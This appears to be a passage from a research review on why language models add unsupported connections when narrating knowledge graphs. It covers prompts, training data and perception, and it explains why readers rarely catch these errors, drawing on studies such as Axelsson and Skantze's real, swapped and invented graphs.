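Models' trouble reading lines is part of a wider weakness in visual perception. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeat and every close variant of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the benchmark, and extra reasoning before answering helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks.

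That 73% is a share of errors on questions chosen partly because at least one model had failed them, so it doesn't estimate how often models misread pictures. Reading a picture of mugs also differs from reading a drawn knowledge graph. *HumanSightBench* (2026) is slightly more relevant, since its 2,876 questions include structured images and visual tracking, and it also reports consistent weaknesses on tasks that are easy for people.

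The finding about reasoning matters for narration because asking a model to think longer is the easiest fix to try. Longer reasoning can help a model catch arithmetic errors, but it helps much less when the model never detected where a line ended. An edge guessed from background knowledge will usually still seem plausible when the model reconsiders it.

### The same graph as text and as a picture

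do Valle Miranda, Opdahl and Nalepa (2026), in *Graph Visualizations in Prompts for Knowledge Graph Question Answering*, come nearest to a direct comparison. They gave models the same triples as text, as text plus a drawing or, for one model, as a drawing alone, and asked questions whose answers were in the graph. That model, Qwen3.5-35B, scored an F1 of 72.3 from the text. With only the drawing it lost 9.4 points, and precision and recall both fell, so it gave more wrong answers as well as missing more right ones.

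Adding a drawing to the text helped slightly, by an average of 1.85 points across six models and 1,500 questions. Nearly all of the gain came from graphs of at most seven triples, where it averaged 4.65 points, compared with under half a point on larger graphs. One likely reason, noted in *See or Say Graphs* (2025), is that an image has a fixed resolution and loses structural detail as the graph grows. The effect also depended on layout. For Qwen3.5-35B, a tidy left-to-right drawing added 2.4 points, separate small pictures of each path added 3.0, and a force-directed drawing (which spreads nodes out as if they repelled each other) reduced the score by 0.4.

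Two of the questions show how a drawing can help or mislead. One asked which of baseball player Iván Rodríguez's teams won the 2003 World Series. From text alone, the model chose the Texas Rangers, where half of the supplied paths ended. With the drawing, it found the Miami Marlins, the only team connected to both Rodríguez and the 2003 championship. The other asked which of Judy Garland's husbands was born in Garfield. The model correctly answered Mickey Deans from text alone, but with a crowded drawing its answers included James A. Garfield, the US president.

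When the underlying data is available, these results favour giving the model the triples as text, with a drawing as an optional addition for small graphs. When the only source is a whiteboard photograph, it is sensible to have the model list the edges first so that a person can check them against the picture before the model writes any prose.

This comparison concerns answering questions. Zhang and colleagues did ask for descriptions, but they supplied each graph only as an image. There appears to be no published study that gives a model the same graph as text and as an image, asks for the same narration each time, and counts the invented connections in each. The loss of 9.4 points suggests that narration from the image would be worse, but a question tests one part of a graph, while a narrator may use every edge and can add edges that the graph doesn't contain.

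## What models add when they write about a graph, and why

A model can read every triple in a graph correctly and still write things the graph does not contain. Memory is the obvious explanation when a model that read about Marie Curie in training mentions Paris and Pierre, though the graph includes neither. Memory could not explain an invented meeting between Anna Keller and Paul Brandt, whom no model has read about. If models also add details about such people, they must be drawing on something other than stored facts about individuals.

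### Real, swapped and invented people

In 2023, Axelsson and Skantze tested GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. The error rates are out of date, but unlike an ordinary benchmark, the test's design separates memory from other causes. They drew 70 connected graphs of seven triples from Wikidata, each centred on a person and limited to 184 relations that often occur with people. They then made two more versions of each graph, with the same shape and relations but different entities.

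The factual version keeps Wikidata's own entities. The counterfactual version replaces each entity with a random real one of the same type, so a real person might end up with someone else's birthplace and employer. The fictional version uses invented entities, which the researchers got by asking GPT-3 for names that no one would recognise. They also kept dates in their original order, so that people would rarely die before they were born. This didn't catch years inside names, and one counterfactual person born in 1975 takes part in a 1970 sporting event.

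GPT-3.5 was prompted first to turn one triple into a sentence, and then to insert the other six into that sentence while keeping it as short as possible. Neither prompt allowed any other information or commentary, so each of the 210 texts was supposed to be a single sentence stating seven facts.

Three crowdworkers per text judged whether it stated, omitted or contradicted each triple. Their agreement was barely better than chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.016, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa can be low when nearly all answers are the same, and about 96% of these triples were in fact fine, but Axelsson and Skantze reasonably discarded the labels and classified all 1,470 triples themselves. They also counted the additions themselves, after pilot tests with crowdworkers again produced low agreement. The paper gives no agreement figure for the researchers' own labels,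 and a grader could tell from a phrase like "Sultan of the Deep" which version they were grading.

| Version | Triples stated | Triples omitted | Triples contradicted | Texts with an addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 471 | 2 | 17 | 12 of 70 |
| Counterfactual | 470 | 8 | 12 | 10 of 70 |
| Fictional | 468 | 13 | 9 | 9 of 70 |

Each row covers 490 triples. A test on the three triple columns together found that the version made a difference (p = 0.033). Axelsson and Skantze then made nine narrower comparisons, which lowered the threshold for significance to about 0.0056. Two of them passed, both between factual and fictional graphs:

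- the balance of stated to omitted triples (p = 0.0047), since GPT-3.5 omitted more facts about invented people;
- the balance of omitted to contradicted triples (p = 0.0013), since its errors about real people were mostly contradictions and its errors about invented people were more often omissions.

The fall in contradictions from 17 to 9 was not significant relative to the triples that the texts stated correctly, and neither was any comparison involving the counterfactual graphs. GPT-3.5 produced about the same number of faulty triples with all three versions (19, 20 and 22), but it tended to misstate facts about real people and omit facts about invented ones. This pattern calls for some caution because the tests treat all triples as independent, although seven of them share each sentence.

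Additions did not differ significantly between factual and fictional graphs (p = 0.80), but with only 70 texts per version, a fairly large difference could have gone undetected. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 8 percentage points fewer additions for real people to 16 points more.

### Joining triples that stand apart

Axelsson and Skantze also published a list of the additions, which is more informative than the counts. Most of the additions connect two triples from the graph in a way that neither triple supports.

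| Version | What the triples give | What the text adds |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | The subject wrote in French and died in Paris | The subject was French |
| Factual | The subject worked at TU Dresden, a university, and died | The subject was still employed there at death |
| Factual | The subject became king and had a child named Fusu | The child came before the throne |
| Counterfactual | An artist made a certain painting and has paintings in the Kunstmuseum | That painting is in the Kunstmuseum |
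| Fictional | The subject was Sultan of the Deep and replaced her mother | She replaced her mother as Sultan |
| Fictional | The subject worked in a certain field, and Defender Kael influenced her | Kael influenced her in that field |
| Fictional | The subject works in Ugolaver and has a child | The child is in Ugolaver with her |

These are all reasonable guesses. If a woman replaced her mother and was Sultan, she most likely took over the throne, but she could also have replaced her mother as head of a guild and become Sultan later. The Kunstmuseum sentence is a real example of the same error as the invented attribution to Brandt in the first section. A second counterfactual text contains the same mistake about the National Gallery, and in both cases the artist's works could hang in several places.

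Turning triples into ordinary prose can lead to this kind of error. Triples are listed without any stated connection, while a sentence has to put them in some order and link them with words such as "as", "while", "before" and "with", each of which can add a claim that is not in the triples. The prompts may have made such additions more likely, since they required a single sentence and banned semicolons. A writer who can use full stops can write "She was Sultan of the Deep. She replaced her mother." and leave the connection open. Axelsson and Skantze did not test whether a looser format would have produced fewer additions.

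In other cases the linking phrase comes from the conventions of biography. In four of the listed texts, including at least one from each version, the subject is "survived by" a relative. Obituaries routinely use this phrase, so it seems to fit when one triple gives a death and another gives a wife. But the graph doesn't record which of the two died first. In one fictional text, the subject is survived by both a father and a spouse.

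In two counterfactual texts, the model added only the word "despite". One subject has paintings in a gallery "despite" being a pharaoh, and another wrote in Russian "despite" being depicted by the *Primavera*. Swapping the entities had produced these strange combinations, and the model marked them as strange even though no triple represents a conflict between the two facts.

A few additions don't fit this account. One text gives 1946 as a year of death although no triple mentions that year, and another places a fort in the 6th arrondissement of Paris. The published list also has only seven fictional additions, not the nine counted, so the pattern among invented people is based on very few cases.

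### How much of this is memory?

GPT-3.5 was not recalling a fact about the Sultan when it wrote that she succeeded her mother, so stored facts about the people in a graph can't be the only source of additions. The "invented" names came from GPT-3, a close relative of GPT-3.5, and may have been less new than the researchers intended. But even if GPT-3.5 knew the names, it would also have needed a matching stored fact about a succession or a marriage each time, which is unlikely across seven separate texts.

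However, the argument rules out only memory of particular people. Models also learn general expectations from their training text, which describes many thrones that passed from parent to child and many deaths that left a widow. Models guess edges in pictures in a similar way.

The experiment also does not rule out a role for memory when the people are real. Two of the factual additions could be recall, since one names Raghad Hussein's mother and the other makes Emperor Shun the subject's predecessor, but GPT-3.5 might also have inferred both from neighbouring triples. The factual graphs came from random people in Wikidata, many of them presumably obscure, so the model may have had little to remember about them. The prompts also told it to add nothing, which would suppress the extra details a model might otherwise include about someone famous. Repeating the experiment with well-known people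 and a looser prompt would be a better test of whether models add facts from memory.

The result means that investigators can't rely on private data to prevent hallucination. A model with no training data about the people in a payments graph can still write that one of them approved a transfer "as" finance director, when the graph records only the approval and the person's job, not a link between them.

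### Accurate dates and less accurate explanations

If the trouble lies in connecting facts, models should do better on isolated facts than on explanations of how those facts relate. *KnowledgeTrail* (Suh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of this from a different task. In its system, a user builds a historical timeline by asking GPT-4 for events, then asks for a paragraph on how they are connected. After a study with 12 participants, the researchers checked what the model had written.

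| Content checked | Accurate | Average accuracy across sessions |
|---|---|---|
| The event happened | 415 of 424 | 98.3% |
| The year is right | 416 of 424 | 98.1% |
| Descriptions | 48 of 48 | 100% |
| Explanations of relationships | 52 of 61 | 87.0% |

These figures measure factual accuracy, not faithfulness to a graph, because GPT-4 generated the events itself instead of working from a graph. An explanation could be accurate yet contain many facts that a graph of the same events would lack. The contrast is still suggestive, because the years resemble the values in a triple and the explanations resemble the prose between triples.

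The comparison is flawed because it sets a year, which is one claim, against a paragraph of explanation that may connect eight events. If a paragraph made eight independent claims, each with a 98.1% chance of being right, all eight would be right about 86% of the time, which is almost exactly the observed rate. Explanations may therefore score lower only because they contain more claims, and explaining a relationship may be no harder for the model than dating an event. Testing this would require counting the claims in each paragraph and scoring them one by one.

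The one relationship error that Suh and colleagues print also shows how hard these errors are to judge. GPT-4 had written that the First Peloponnesian War helped strengthen Athens and so made the Parthenon a testament to its power. The researchers marked this wrong because the Peloponnesian War began in 431 BC, after the other events. But the First Peloponnesian War was an earlier conflict, from about 460 to 445 BC, and work on the Parthenon began in 447. The war may not have strengthened Athens, but the dates don't rule out GPT-4's claim. There were only nine errors among 61 explanations, so correcting a single misjudged case raises the pooled accuracy from 85% to 87%.

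### Training texts that go beyond their graphs

Training examples also teach some models to add information that is not in the graph. Training a model to describe graphs requires many pairs of graph and text, which are slow to write by hand, so several research groups have automatically matched sentences from Wikipedia with triples from a knowledge graph. The people who wrote those sentences were not working from a graph, so the sentences usually contain information that the matched triples lack.

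*Hallucination Mitigation in Natural Language Generation from Large-Scale Open-Domain Knowledge Graphs* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduces GraphNarrative, a dataset of about 8.8 million such pairs. The program that built it finds the entities mentioned in a Wikipedia sentence, looks them up in Freebase (a large public graph that Google once ran), and collects the edges between them. It misses an entity if it fails to recognise the name or if Freebase has no entry. Better matching would only partly solve this, because no knowledge graph contains everything people write about.

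Ungrounded entities and relations are those that appear in a sentence but not in its graph. Shi and colleagues had three people count them in 100 graph-sentence pairs from GraphNarrative. Priyanka and colleagues cite He and colleagues (2025) for lower figures on the same dataset and for figures on two others.

| Dataset | Ungrounded entities per pair | Ungrounded relations per pair |
|---|---|---|
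| GraphNarrative (Shi and colleagues) | 1.16 | 1.34 |
| GraphNarrative (quoted by Priyanka and colleagues) | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| EventNarrative | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| TEKGEN | 0.84 | 0.92 |

EventNarrative and TEKGEN pair Wikipedia text with Wikidata triples. The two counts for GraphNarrative differ by almost a factor of two, so these numbers are a poor basis for ranking the datasets. By either count, though, a typical training pair has more than one ungrounded item in total.

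A dataset can look much cleaner if one checks the graph against the text instead of the text against the graph. For *EventNarrative* (2021), three annotators checked 500 pairs and found that the text supported about 96% of the entities and 95% of the relations in the graphs. This check catches triples that the text doesn't support but misses anything in the text that has no triple. Shi and colleagues measured both directions for GraphNarrative and found that the average sentence had 1.34 relations that were missing from its graph, but left out only 0.04 relations that the graph contained.

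Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Ontology-Free General-Domain Knowledge Graph-to-Text Generation*, studied the same problem by having people, and GPT-4o on a larger sample, mark the parts of a text that nobody could guess from its triples. GenWiki, TEKGEN and LAGRANGE, all automatically matched datasets, had relatively large amounts of such text. Priyanka and colleagues quote a share of 65% for GenWiki.

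The usual training objective explains why this matters. A model learns by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(y_i\mid y_{<i},G)$$

where *G* is the graph and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the words of the reference text. For each word, the model should give a high probability to what the human wrote, given the graph and the words so far. The formula makes no distinction between words that the graph supports and words that it doesn't. If a reference text calls a film an "American comedy" and the graph has only the director and the cast, the model still gets a better score for predicting "American comedy". The best it can do is learn which nationality and genre are most common in such sentences. When it later writes about a new film, it fills the same slot with the likeliest value.

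Shi and colleagues cite a model trained on TEKGEN that called Neff Maiava an Albanian actor, though its graph contained only his birth and death dates. He was a wrestler from American Samoa.

Some recent training texts deliberately include information that isn't in their graphs. *KARLA* (2026) prompts a language model to enrich the text with general world knowledge so that it reads naturally. The model must tag the values that come from the supplied triples and leave the added knowledge untagged. A program can therefore tell the two apart, which it couldn't do with a plain Wikipedia sentence.

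### What happens when the extra text is removed

Shi and colleagues tested the effect of ungrounded text by cutting it out of the training sentences and leaving the graphs alone. Their trimming method works as follows:

1. The program joins each entity name into a single token, so that "Backup Software" counts as one word.
2. It builds a dependency parse of the sentence, a tree that connects each word to the word it depends on grammatically.
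3. For each triple, it finds the shortest path through this tree between the subject and the object.
4. It marks the leftmost and the rightmost word on any of these paths.
5. It keeps everything between those two words, deletes the rest, and restores the original names.

One example sentence describes the program FlyBack as open-source backup software for Linux, based on Git and modelled loosely on Apple's Time Machine. The graph's three triples link FlyBack to backup software, Linux and Git. The leftmost word on the paths is "FlyBack" and the rightmost is "Git", so trimming removes everything after "Git", including the comparison with Time Machine.

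The paths are meant to preserve the words that express a relation, even if those words come before or after both names. In "At the University of Graz, Anna Keller studied painting", the path between the university and Keller runs through "studied", so the trimmed sentence keeps the verb and loses only "painting".

Because the method cuts only the two ends, additions in the middle survive. In the FlyBack sentence, "open-source" stays although no triple mentions it.

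Shi and colleagues then trained two copies of T5-large, a small language model from Google. They trained one on the original sentences and the other on the trimmed ones. Three people scored 100 training pairs in both forms, and later 100 test graphs with the output of both models. They saw the pairs in random order each time. All figures are averages per text.

| | Training text: original | Training text: trimmed | Output after original text | Output after trimmed text |
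|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added entities | 1.16 | 0.31 | 1.64 | 0.26 |
| Added relations | 1.34 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 0.30 |
| Missing relations | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Grammar (5 is best) | 4.79 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 4.36 |

Added entities fell by 84% and added relations by 78%. Given three triples about the film *Goldie Gets Along*, the model trained on the original sentences called it a 1951 American comedy, although the graph had no year, country or genre. The other model gave only the director and the two actors. For a graph containing only a place of death, the first model wrote that Arthur Morry died in Brisbane, Queensland, aged 79, and the second wrote only that he died in Brisbane.

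This is good evidence that ungrounded training text causes additions, because the two models had the same architecture and graphs and differed only in their training sentences. However, trimming also shortened the average training sentence from about 35 tokens to 21, and a model that learns to write less has fewer chances to add something. But the sentences shrank by about 40%, while the additions fell by roughly twice that proportion, so brevity alone is unlikely to explain the result.

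Trimming also led the model to leave out somewhat more relations and make more grammatical errors. For one graph, the model produced only the phrase "US Naval Academy in Annapolis, Maryland" instead of a sentence.

### Models that never trained on such pairs

Most people now narrate graphs with general assistants that nobody has specifically fine-tuned on GraphNarrative or a similar dataset, so the trimming experiment doesn't directly explain why these models add information that isn't in the graph. They may have learned a similar habit from ordinary web pages, where a box of structured facts often sits beside an article containing much more information. This is speculation, and testing it would require changing a large model's pretraining data.

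*Generating Faithful Text From a Knowledge Graph with Noisy Reference Text* (Hashem, Wang and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to an answer with an experiment on GPT-3.5. The graphs describe houses for sale in Melbourne, with facts such as the number of bedrooms and the nearest station. The matching texts are real advertisements, which make many claims that are not in the graphs. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 to summarise each graph in the style of a property advertisement, first with no examples and then with up to three of the real advertisements in the prompt.

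| | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported share of the facts in the text | 26.7% | 34.6% |
| Share of the graph's facts that the text includes | 88.2% | 64.4% |

The model's weights did not change, so three examples in a prompt may be enough to pass on some of the habit. A museum might paste three of its existing wall labels into a prompt to show the house style, without noticing that they are also examples of adding information that isn't in the catalogue entry.

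The exact percentages are less certain because they come from 50 houses and ChatGPT did the grading. Hashem and colleagues report that ChatGPT made no mistakes when listing unsupported facts, but in the example they print, it lists an apartment's intercom as unsupported although the graph has a triple for it. BARTScore, an automatic score of how well 1,000 advertisements fit their graphs, did get steadily worse with each added example, but the omissions could also have lowered it. A second automatic score, FactCC, went up and down with no clear trend, although the paper describes both scores as falling.

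Even in the column without examples, more than a quarter of GPT-3.5's facts were unsupported, so the noisy advertisements in the prompt can't be the only cause. Either the model had already learned how estate agents write, or the request for an advertisement itself led it to add facts, and probably both.

Training on text carefully matched to the graph appears to reduce additions. Axelsson and Skantze cite a 2022 comparison by Yin and Wan in which fine-tuned T5 and BART models made practically no additions on any of the knowledge-graph datasets. Priyanka and colleagues found additions in 3 of 110 texts by a T5 model fine-tuned on WebNLG, and in 9 of 110 by the far larger Nemotron-3-Ultra. Those additions were the only faithfulness failures that humans confirmed in Nemotron's texts. The counts are too small to establish a difference between the two models, but they show that a capable recent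 model still adds things when it only has to put a few triples into words.

### Asking for more than the graph holds

Yuan and Färber (2023), in *Evaluating Generative Models for Graph-to-Text Generation*, show how much the output depends on the prompt. They asked ChatGPT to suggest prompts for the task and settled on "Generate text from graph:" for WebNLG. This wording allows a story without requiring one. One of the graphs has two triples, which list World War II among Abner W. Sibal's battles and Joseph Stalin as a commander in that war. The human reference text expresses both in 16 words.

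ChatGPT wrote about 270 words describing Sibal as a commander who led his troops with dedication, earned honours from leaders around the world, and impressed Stalin with his role in the victory. Very little of this looks memorised, because the text has no birthplace, regiment or date, and most of its sentences could describe any soldier. The one specific detail, Sibal's rank as a commander, seems to come from the triple about Stalin.

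Asking a model for a particular genre can lead it to add that genre's conventions, such as "survived by" in a death notice. Yuan and Färber also asked for abstracts of scientific papers, giving the model a title, a list of terms and a small graph. For a paper on Japanese grammar, ChatGPT wrote that the method achieved high accuracy. Abstracts normally end with a result, but the graph contained none. The real abstract gives accuracies above 80% for one particle and below 40% for another.

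Axelsson and Skantze used the same family of models with a prompt that forbade any information or assumptions beyond the triples, and saw no runaway continuations like the one about Sibal. They suggest the prohibition may be the reason. It probably helped, but this isn't a controlled comparison, because the two teams used different editions of WebNLG and presented the triples differently. Even with the strict prompts for the Wikidata graphs, 31 of 210 texts contained additions. Telling a model to add nothing seems to prevent long continuations, but not connecting words that imply more than the triples state.

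Experiments on newer models offer little more. When Priyanka and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a bare prompt, it sometimes added its own commentary, besides making the "Entity H" errors. Given an asteroid called "66063 1998 RO1" and a reference date in 2013, it split the name into pieces and guessed that the object "originated in 1998". Their longer prompt removed these problems too, but it changed several instructions at once and came with worked examples in the main experiments, so we can't tell which change was responsible. They also give only examples for this comparison, not error rates.

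Nobody seems to have tested this more directly on current models by giving them the same graphs, asking once for plain sentences and once for a story or a long report, and counting the unsupported claims in each. Such a test should measure the share of claims that are unsupported as well as their number, because a longer text will almost always contain more additions, and it is unclear whether each sentence also becomes less reliable.

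It probably would, because five triples fill perhaps 40 words. If a museum asks for a 300-word label based on them, the other 260 words have to come from repetition, general background or invention, however accurate the model is. A larger graph would reduce the need for filler, but a longer text gives the model more chances to add something even when it has plenty of facts to report. At the rate of 9 in 110 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, a case summary assembled from 20 short passages would have an 82% chance of containing at least one addition, assuming that the passages are independent and that joining them creates no new errors. The second assumption is optimistic, since most of the additions that Axelsson and Skantze listed occurred where the text joined one fact to another.

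## Why readers do not notice the errors

To catch a claim that the model added, a reader needs the graph, has to know that the text should contain only what is in it, and has to match each sentence to an edge. Readers of a finished narration usually don't have the graph and aren't told about this restriction. A museum visitor, for example, sees the wall label but not the triples in the catalogue database, and isn't told that the label should state only what those triples contain.

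Even with the graph available, checking a claim the model added takes more work than checking one the graph states. A curator confirming that Anna Keller founded Linden Press can stop at the first triple that says so. But to establish that no triple puts Keller and Paul Brandt in Graz at the same time, the curator has to check every triple about either of them, which takes seconds with seven edges and much longer with two hundred.

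### Reading the Marie Curie text without the graph

The Marie Curie text from the first section makes six claims, and only the birthplace, Krakow, contradicts the graph. A visitor who vaguely remembers that Curie came from Poland will take Krakow as confirmation, because it is a large Polish city with an old university. The same visitor would have noticed the error if the text had said Lima.

The true claims make the false one more believable. A sceptical visitor who checks two of the six claims at random will miss Krakow two times out of three, and will then have two confirmed facts as grounds for trusting the rest. Those two may be the unsupported additions, her move to Paris and her marriage to Pierre. EndoAI (2026) reports a trial with 111 medical students in which diagnostic accuracy fell among those shown misleading AI explanations, which similarly mixed truth and error, often arguing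 from accurate premises to a wrong answer. The trial had no group with misleading explanations built on false premises, so it can't show how much the accurate premises contributed.

If the visitor looked up all six claims, they would find that Krakow is wrong but would find no problem with Paris or Pierre, because an encyclopedia can be used to check factuality but not faithfulness. They would also have no reason to look for the missing death year. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, describes the same difficulty with omissions in medical notes, where the reviewer has to recognise what is absent.

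The wording does not help readers either, because the text states Krakow as firmly as 1867. A human writer who was unsure might have written "probably". Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers, and that phrases expressing uncertainty help them judge it better (described in UC Irvine, 2025). For a narrated graph, such phrases would help only if the model used them for the claims that lack a triple.

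### Errors of the right type

Krakow is a type-consistent error, meaning a wrong value of the kind the relation calls for, and it also fits the surrounding facts. The errors in the next table are of this type. The table's examples add Keller's dates (1889 to 1960) and a Graz merchant called Otto Reiner to the made-up graph about Keller and Brandt.

| Claim in the text | What makes it plausible | What the graph holds |
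|---|---|---|
| Keller founded Linden Press "in 1921" | She was 31 or 32 that year | The founding, with no date |
| Reiner was Brandt's patron | Both lived in Graz | Two places of residence |
| Keller and Brandt "met there" | Both attended the university | Two attendances, with no dates |

Readers without the graph can reject a claim only if it conflicts with something they know or have just read. Readers who know when Keller lived would reject a claim that she founded a press in 1821, but she could have founded one in any of about 50 adult years, and at most one of those years is correct. Models tend to make errors that readers cannot detect this way, because a value that is likely in such a sentence usually fits the other facts.

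Wrong links between real items also outnumber pure inventions in news summarization, a related task. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 90 summaries. Wrong attributions made up 58% of the sentences that contradicted the article and 28% of those that could not be confirmed from it. Invented claims accounted for 5% to 6% of each group. A typical wrong attribution merged "A said X" and "B said Y" into a sentence in which both people said both things. Every name and statement in such a sentence comes from the article, just as Brandt and *Harbour at Dusk* both come from the graph.

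An invented reason can be equally hard to notice. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, one AI summary of a patient's record said the decision to increase diabetes medication was made because the patient's control was getting worse, which is a common reason for a higher dose. The full record gave a different reason: the patient had tolerated the starting dose, and the repeat blood test had not yet taken place. A clinician marked the error after going back to the record.

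When readers miss a hallucination, their brains may not register it either. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) measured the brain activity of 27 people as they viewed text from a multimodal model. Their responses to hallucinated words differed from their responses to other words only when they correctly recognised the hallucination. The researchers suggest that fluent, plausible wording dampens the brain's detection of conflict. However, an experiment with only 27 people could have missed a weak response.

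### Whether false text reads more like a story

In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) proposed that hallucinations resemble human storytelling, in which people fill gaps in their knowledge to make a coherent account. They argued that this could make hallucinations valuable. If false text did read more like a story than true text, that would help explain why readers accept it.

Narrativity here is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a text is a story, as estimated by a classifier trained on Reddit posts that experts had marked as stories or not. The scored texts are replies from three dialogue datasets that researchers use to study hallucination. The last column below is the gap between the two means divided by the standard deviation.

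| Dataset | Source of the hallucinated replies | Hallucinated | Truthful | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 | 0.56 |
| BEGIN | People and older models | 0.658 | 0.561 | 0.52 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 | 0.11 |

The gap is moderate in the first two datasets and tiny in HaluEval, the only one with hallucinations from a modern chat model. A randomly chosen hallucinated reply from HaluEval would score higher than a randomly chosen truthful one only about 53% of the time. The FaithDial gap could have another cause, because the "truthful" group there includes generic and uncooperative replies, which contain no false statements but hardly tell a story either.

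The evidence on coherence is weaker still. The paper describes hallucinated replies as more coherent, but its analysis compares coherence with narrativity, not with truth. That link is also very weak, with a pseudo R² of 0.004, where 0 means that narrativity does not help predict coherence.

These results probably do not transfer to narrated graphs, because a reply in a conversation may or may not tell a story, whereas a requested story about a graph is narrative in its true sentences too. The idea fits graphs better when applied to joining phrases such as "survived by", which make the text flow but add unsupported claims. Removing them would probably make the text more faithful but less like a story. However, Sui and colleagues did not test human readers, so even for dialogue it is unknown whether higher narrativity makes a false statement harder to spot.

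### A plausible thesaurus

A whole set of connections can also look right while differing from its source. Boudourides (2026), in *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from OpenAI, to rebuild 30 entries of the 1911 edition of Roget's *Thesaurus*. Each entry lists words for one idea and refers to related entries. He turned the original and the reconstruction into graphs and divided the number of nodes they shared by the number of different nodes in the two together:

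$$J=\frac{|R\cap G|}{|R\cup G|}=\frac{305}{3469}=0.088$$

The model generated 1,066 nodes, of which 761 (71.4%) had no counterpart among the 2,708 nodes from Roget. Boudourides calls this share the source-mismatch rate.

These figures measure how well the model rebuilt each entry from memory when given only its title. They are not error rates for narration, because a model narrating a graph has the triples in the prompt and can copy them. The method also makes the reconstruction look worse than it was. The prompt limited each word list to 10 to 20 items, so with this many generated nodes the overlap could not have exceeded 0.39 even if all of them had been right. Only exact matches counted, so a good modern synonym was scored as a mismatch.

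The wrong entries still look plausible. Under "Dextrality", Roget lists words for right-handedness and the right side, such as "dexter" and "starboard". The model produced "deftness", "nimble" and "handy", which are words for manual skill. They make sense under that title, and a reader would need the 1911 edition to find out that none of them belongs there. This was the only entry that shared no words with Roget's. In the others, the model kept to the topic but replaced much of the vocabulary.

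Boudourides also asked the model for facts about philosophers and compared 1,527 records with Wikidata. The model gave Kuno Fischer's birth date as 22 April 1824, but Wikidata has 23 July 1824. It named Franz Brentano as an influence on Carl Stumpf, for whom Wikidata lists only Bernard Bolzano. Brentano taught Stumpf, so a historian of philosophy would accept the claim. In a narration meant to follow the Wikidata record, it would still be an unsupported addition, and the historian's expertise would make it harder to notice.

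### Judging a text without its source

Researchers have tested how well readers spot factual errors, mostly in answers to questions. In *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 560 people rated the accuracy of genuine, slightly wrong and badly wrong answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Some saw only the answer, some also saw three search results, and some ran their own web search.

| | Genuine | Slightly wrong | Badly wrong |
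|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| With search results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| With own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Without search results, people rated slightly wrong answers only 0.32 points below genuine ones, and rated even badly wrong answers at the middle of the scale. Search results widened the gap between genuine answers and both kinds of wrong answer, probably because about nine in ten results contained a correct answer. People who enjoy analytical thinking gave lower ratings to badly wrong answers but not to slightly wrong ones, so effort alone doesn't seem to be enough to catch subtle errors. Krakow would count as a slight error, as would most of the additions models make to graphs.

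Even readers with professional training can miss errors. *Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025) tested 142 trainee general practitioners on answers from ChatGPT-4o, including correct answers with flawed explanations. According to *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), medical trainees detected hallucinations with 55% accuracy overall and 44.2% in complex cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing if half the answers were wrong.

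### When the source is available but nobody opens it

A link to the graph helps only if the reader follows it, and people often don't. In an experiment described in Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow*, about 800 people learned about a topic from a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources, and only about one in four clicked on any of the links. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that links can increase reliance if people take them as a sign of credibility.

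For *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens Institute of Technology, 2025), Tiffany Li and colleagues built a statistics tutor with planted errors. They gave 177 learners an online textbook, access to search engines and a small bonus for reporting problems, but the learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Learners who saw the errors got 25% to 30% of the related practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% in a group whose tutor made none. Some learners checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already believed, and a type-consistent error does not create such a conflict.

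In a study reported by Epocrates, a medical reference service, physicians reviewing AI drafts of replies to patients sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without edits. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the same study, adds that they missed two thirds of the errors on average, so an edited draft can still contain the error.

People are more likely to open the evidence when checking is the task. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which participants had to accept or decline a model's verdict on each claim and could open two evidence passages with a click. Of the participants, 64% opened both passages for every claim, and only three people opened none. The evidence was about as easy to reach as the links in the ChatGPT experiment, so the difference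 probably came from the request to check, which a visitor reading a wall label does not receive.

### When the source is beside the text

People who are given the source and asked to compare it with the text still have to match each statement to the relevant part of the source. In *eTracer*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people to find statements that the source material contradicted.

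| What readers saw | Contradictions found |
|---|---|
| The full source documents | 27.9% |
| Supporting sentences linked to each statement | 23.4% |
| Supporting and contradicting sentences linked to each statement | 51.9% |

Readers missed more than 70% of the contradictions even with the whole source in front of them. Links to supporting sentences alone did not improve detection. Chu and colleagues suspect that readers who see some support assume the statement has been verified, though with 30 people the small drop in detection could be due to chance. The same could happen with a graph. An interface that links "they met there" to the two triples about the University of Graz would seem to confirm the meeting.

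Axelsson and Skantze's crowdworkers agreed barely better than chance on which triples a text expressed, even though they had only seven triples to read. The source material in this project takes much longer to read and is harder to use. The accompanying benchmark mixes several documents, some written to contradict others, and many of the contradictions take several steps of reasoning to find.

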